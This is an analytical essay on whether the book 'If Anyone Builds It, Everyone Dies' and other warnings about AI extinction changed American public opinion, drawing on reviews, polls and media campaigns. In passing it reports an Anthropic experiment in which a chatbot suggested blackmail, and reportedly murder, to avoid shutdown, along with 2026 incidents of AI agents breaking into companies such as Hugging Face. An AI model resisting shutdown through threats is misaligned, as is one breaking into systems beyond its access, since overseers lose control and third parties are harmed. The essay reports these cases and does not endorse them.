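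Some specialists agree, including ones who reject the conclusion. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and recommends the book to lay readers though it finds the thesis unpersuasive. The LessWrong *Book Review* also calls the book the best long explanation for newcomers, and would only add "probably" before "dies". Alexander expected tens of thousands of people who had heard only a sentence or two of the argument to read several chapters of it, and he thought this clearly worthwhile.

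Some readers mainly wanted facts, though both sides tend to treat the choice as one between parables and technical detail. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes looking forward to an account of how modern AI works and why safety research is likely to fail, and being disappointed. The social scientist thought the book was at its best when it discussed real oddities, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of letters that chatbots reacted to strangely. Transformer's reviewer wanted far more evidence that the authors' fears were starting to come true, and would have cut five pages on the Chernobyl disaster to make room. Readers can follow a true story about an AI misbehaving as easily as a fable about birds, and they can look it up.

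Invented details can also put readers off. Alexander warned that every twist in Sable's story gave readers another chance to decide that it sounded crazy. This happened to the Occam's Typewriter reviewer, who found blackmail, cyberattacks and faked video calls believable but felt that the authors damaged their credibility when they described an AI boiling the oceans. Tversky and Kahneman found that details make a story more convincing when they fit what people already expect, and strange details may well make it less convincing.

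### Whether to say it bluntly

While helping to award grants, Alexander asked MIRI why anyone should fund it when newer groups had more staff and more famous allies. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity". Most people in AI safety speak cautiously because they are unsure and because they believe caution keeps governments, universities and companies willing to listen. MIRI's leaders are nearly certain and believe the public is tired of careful phrasing. Alexander observes that each side thinks its honest opinion also happens to be the better publicity.

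A few months before the book came out, Soares argued for bluntness in an essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They can treat extinction as a serious danger if people who fear it say so plainly, but will conclude that the fear is embarrassing if those people sound embarrassed or talk about some milder risk instead. His evidence was largely his own conversations about the danger, including with people in government, and people who agree to talk to the head of MIRI may be unusually ready to hear about it.

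This was a change of approach for an institute that had sounded resigned. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with a post from April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that it was obvious humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

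Jeremy Williams, who writes about the environment, is one reader whose response both sides could cite. He found the title so hyperbolic that he left a free copy unread. But he kept seeing the book mentioned, and people he respected recommended it, so he read it and reviewed it in November 2026. The title that put him off may also be part of the reason people were still talking about the book a year later. He learned some things about machine learning from it, but objected to its certainty and to people "throwing down universal annihilation" in a debate that was already hard enough. He thought there were many good reasons to slow AI down, and that books like this one polarised people who might have agreed on them.

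Williams and many others disliked the book's certainty, but a writer can be blunt without being certain. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was as plain as anything in the book, and it left a large chance that he was wrong. The title also leads readers to argue about the word "everyone". Asked by a commenter for a probability, the social scientist replied that extinction couldn't be ruled out or quantified, and that the title had set its authors an unreasonably high burden of proof. But the reviewer accepted at least a 10% chance that more than half of humanity would die or suffer severely, and would "instantly" press a button that paused AI if it had no side effects.

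Even an unequivocal book may not hold the public's attention for long. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 interview with Soares, opens by recalling the open letters and warnings of a few years earlier. It says that people have since started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and have stopped talking about the end of the world. This is one interviewer's impression, but it suggests that a bestseller can reach many readers without changing what other people talk about.

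## What books and warnings have done to public opinion

More and more Americans think of AI when someone asks them what could end humanity. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list, in order of probability, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts everyone whose list includes AI or something close to it, such as robots or computers, but not "technology". *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results ("xrisk" is short for existential risk):

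| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory recruits about 300 American adults through Prolific. With samples of that size, chance could move each figure up or down by three to five points. The rise from 12% to 15% may therefore be due to chance, but a jump as large as the one in 2026 would happen by chance less than one time in 100. During that jump, the share grew by more than a point a month, about as fast as in the months after ChatGPT came out and almost three times as fast as between April 2024 and December 2025.

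The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, because some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously. If the share of careless answers stays about the same, it distorts every survey similarly, so the rise between surveys is more reliable than the 34% itself.

### Naming a danger and agreeing that it is one

An open-ended question measures whether people connect AI with extinction unprompted. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov instead gave 1,128 Americans a list and asked which items were "the most likely to cause human extinction". They could choose up to three, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. A list reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. A rating question prompts them even more because it names a single danger, so someone who has never thought about AI and extinction together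 can still answer "somewhat concerned".

The Observatory's question doesn't measure probability either. Each person can list only three events, so someone who gives extinction by AI a 5% chance will leave it out if nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic each seem more likely, and someone who gives it one chance in a million will include it if almost everything else seems even less likely. More people can also name AI simply because they have stopped worrying about something else. The Observatory calls people who name AI "aware" of the risk, but many of the other 66% may have heard the warnings and ranked three other events above it.

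Pollsters who name the danger get much higher figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay on a commentary blog, describes two such polls. YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and Public First surveyed 2,064 for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Evan Hubinger gave his estimate. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. The table also includes Jain's poll of registered voters and a YouGov question that doesn't mention AI.

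| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | How much risk there is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
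| YouGov, on technology in general | How concerned people are that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |

The two questions about likelihood probably measured different things. Otherwise, belief in the danger would have halved between October 2025 and June 2026 while the share of people naming AI unprompted rose. Humanity could be "destroyed" in ways that leave survivors, and registered voters are not the same group as all adults. Comparing answers to one question over time would be a better way to tell whether opinion has changed.

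Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure, and agreeing with its question required accepting the least. "Could potentially" covers very small chances, and a person who gives extinction a 1% chance can reasonably be somewhat concerned. Only 38% said they were very concerned. Politico's question offered degrees of risk, and 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says in its subheading that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", which obscures the fact that 37% chose a stronger answer.

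The answer about technology in general looks odd beside the others because AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. Part of the gap arises because the YouGov question is about something that "will" happen. Support theory suggests that another part arises because "AI" brings particular dangers to mind and "a technology" may not.

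In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ...". Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up survey, some of those who disagreed accepted that AI was a problem but thought it absurd to compare it with nuclear war. Others probably read "alongside" more loosely and agreed without thinking the dangers equal. The original report, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, warns that people who agree with the statement may not support particular policies, and that people who disagree may support some.

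The best polls on AI in general don't cover extinction. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. It leaves out polls whose participants sign themselves up, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. The Observatory's participants and YouGov's also sign themselves up. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, which makes its survey the strongest of those on human survival, whatever one thinks of its wording.

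In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the answer options affected the results a lot. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Roser also cites Quinnipiac's later question about survival and concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" means any chance at all.

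In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents held that view in a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. They may have been thinking of extinction, but people worried about their jobs or their children's schoolwork would give the same answer.

### What could have caused the rise

Many things happened between the Observatory's surveys, and several of them could have led people to name AI.

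| Possible cause | When | Observatory's share before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | 7% eight years later, with no earlier survey |
| ChatGPT, and people's own use of AI | From November 2022 | 7% to 12% in the first few months |
| The Center for AI Safety's statement | May 2023 | 12% to 15% |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | 15% to 24% |
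| The break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | 24% to 34% |
| Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate | September 2026 | No later survey in the series |

The evidence that the 2023 statement changed public opinion is weaker than its fame suggests. The share of people who thought of AI as a cause of extinction had already risen from 7% to 12% when the statement came out, and it was only three points higher eleven months later. General attitudes toward AI changed much more in that period. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

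The Observatory's figures rose later, and general unease about AI can't easily explain the rise. According to Semafor, the annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University showed attitudes improving for two years before they worsened in 2026, when the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%. So people were naming AI more often as a cause of extinction while their views of it were improving in other ways.

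**Jobs and data centres** present the same difficulty. In surveys by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers public opinion that October. These worries explain why people dislike AI, but losing a job to a machine is no reason to think AI could kill everyone. Anger about job losses could still make people more willing to believe it. But the two concerns don't always rise together. Later in 2025, YouGov found that more people were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, while fewer expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

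**People's own use of AI** could raise or lower their concern about it. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, 22% of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement said that AI was not yet a threat. One of them couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. People who argued in 2023 that AI was too weak to be a threat can no longer rely on that argument if they have since watched an AI agent do a day's work. But people who use AI to help with email every morning can come to see it as harmless.

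Research on how AI use relates to fear of AI is also mixed. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. This compares countries, so it doesn't show that the people who use AI are the ones who fear it, and wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of individuals. In one, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, and in another, people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more.

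The incidents of 2026 fit the timing of the ten-point rise best. The Observatory's post attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" that received heavy media coverage, though it presents this as a personal impression. The focus groups support this explanation, because hearing about the Hugging Face break-in persuaded people in them. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before, even in August, but a rise of that size requires only one person in ten to have heard something and changed their answer.

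It is less clear that the September warnings changed opinion. SmarterArticles writes that they "did move the numbers" and cites Politico's 63%, but gives no earlier result for the same question. When Quinnipiac polled people in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When it repeated the question in late September, after the break-in, the resignation and Hubinger's estimate, 53% did. This shows that a very large audience heard the warnings without turning against AI in general, though the warnings may still have made people more afraid of extinction.

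YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Both groups could read the books, use the chatbots and follow the news about the hacks, yet only liberals became more worried, which makes any single cause less plausible. Some people may have taken their view from politicians they trust. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and later called such fears a hoax. The gap may also have grown because conservatives were more willing to defend an industry on good terms with the administration, or because some worried conservatives stopped calling themselves conservative.

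The political split also affects the Observatory's series. One critic of Georgiadis's study said that people on Prolific are more liberal than most Americans. If so, a rise concentrated among liberals will look larger on Prolific than in the whole country.

### Why no survey isolates a book's effect

The share naming AI rose by nine points between two of the Observatory's surveys, which were 20 months apart. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was on sale for only the last three of those months, and the surveys do not show how much of the rise came before then.

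The book's readers can directly account for very little of the rise. Nine per cent of American adults is about 24 million people. Even a million American readers, a huge success for a book of this kind, would be less than 0.4% of adults, or about one person in a sample of 300. *Superintelligence* also became a bestseller, and eight years later only 7% named AI.

Asking people whether they had read the book wouldn't solve the problem, because people who buy a book about extinction by AI are probably more worried than others before they open it. Readers and non-readers would differ even if the book had persuaded nobody. A better study would offer free copies to half of a large random sample and ask everyone the Observatory's question some months later. It would still miss most of a successful book's effect, because people who weren't given one would hear about it from reviewers, podcasts and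 friends.

### How a book reaches people who don't read it

Journalists and experts help spread what sociologists call *frames*, ready-made ways of understanding a subject. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied frames about AI by analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewing 57 AI professionals. They found disputes over whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. In the research they draw on, frames pass between elites, the media and the public, and people adapt them along the way. Once someone has a frame, it is hard to interest them in a more nuanced position. A book could therefore influence many people who have never heard of it, if the few who write articles and make videos about AI adopt its frame.

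Brauner and colleagues cite a similar argument from 2019 that public fear of existential risk may come more from experts' statements than from anything AI has done. That was reasonable in 2019, but AI systems have since broken into real companies, so people can now judge incidents as well as statements.

Campaigners used to concentrate on elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes wealthy technology donors who spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading leading institutions to take existential risk seriously. By April 2026, some groups had turned to online video creators. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute,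 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got far more views by paying other creators than from its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from AI, had 5.8 million.

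These audiences are far larger than a book's, but view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds. Many viewers live outside the United States, and some leave after a few seconds. Even 1.6 million different American adults would be only 0.6% of the country's adults. It would take many such videos, or many viewers telling other people, to produce the rise the Observatory measured.

Videos can carry arguments from the books to voters and legislators who have never read them. Hank Green, who presents on SciShow, interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an unsponsored video on his personal channel. He leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and he also interviewed critics of the AI companies' hype, so his audience heard the book's argument along with doubts about it. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded a research nonprofit,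 appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI. In September, Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence. These events do not prove that a book changed Sanders's mind.

The argument can change on its way to the public. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The new title may have been accurate, but people who saw only the title would have learned nothing about the test conditions. Ladish had a milder version of the same problem when he talked to strangers in bars. Saying "I think we might all die" worked,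 while technical terms meant nothing to them.

Political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump oppose the campaigners, calling them "doomers" and accusing them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' bad opinion of AI. But Pew's measure of that opinion hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, the period when most of the paid videos appeared.

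### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to these campaigns whether or not they persuade people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, has said that focusing on existential threats takes attention away from "things that are really important right now". She and others have in mind harms such as biased software, false information and the loss of privacy.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In survey experiments published in 2025, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them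 more than catastrophe did.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. It fits a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, taken just after weeks of news about rogue agents, in which 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. But people in an experiment can rate themselves very concerned about everything at once, even though their attention is limited. A few headlines are also very different from months of coverage, in which a story about extinction may push another story off the front page.

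The stronger form of the objection is that institutions could neglect present harms even if every voter remained as worried about them as before, because legislators have time for only so many bills, and donors and newspapers also have to choose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, allowing companies to steer it towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about future systems.

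They reply by asking whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the growth better than warnings do. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did academics, politicians and people from civil society, who don't share the executives' interests.

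These replies show that critics have not proved their case, but distraction may still occur. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, has said that the money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field, according to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. She said policymakers now see AI safety as a side to take, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. To test whether distraction occurs, researchers would have to know what legislators and donors would have done otherwise. Donors who paid for research on superintelligence might otherwise have funded civil rights groups, or something unrelated to AI. Campaigns can also help both causes. The Future of Life Institute's declaration of priorities, whose signatories included labour unions,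 called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable, and rules on accountability would apply to present harms too.

### Belief without priority

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things people think important. An issue can have very low salience even when most people say it worries them, because they may be more worried about prices or their health.

Most of the voters in Jain's poll who expected AI to drive humanity extinct did not include AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters did, and about two thirds of that 6% did not say that extinction was likely. Those two thirds were presumably thinking of jobs, data centres or children, the kind of concern that also did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test.

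SmarterArticles argues that people's behaviour shows the same gap. Its main example is a march in London on 28 February 2026, which drew about 300 people and which the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay also notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries Gallup asked Americans about in March. Neither example shows how people responded to the September warnings, which came months later. AI's absence from the list also reflects what Gallup thought worth asking about, not how Americans would have ranked it.

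Jain's poll also predates the break-in and the September warnings, so it can't show whether they changed AI's rank. Polls from the autumn show wide support for action, but which action people choose depends on the options they are given. In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted to carry on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted slower development but not an end to it. Many who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if offered one.

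People could answer all of these questions without giving anything up or putting AI ahead of another issue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. A politician who backed such a law would annoy few voters, but ignoring the subject would also have lost few votes if AI still ranked as low in the autumn as it did in June.
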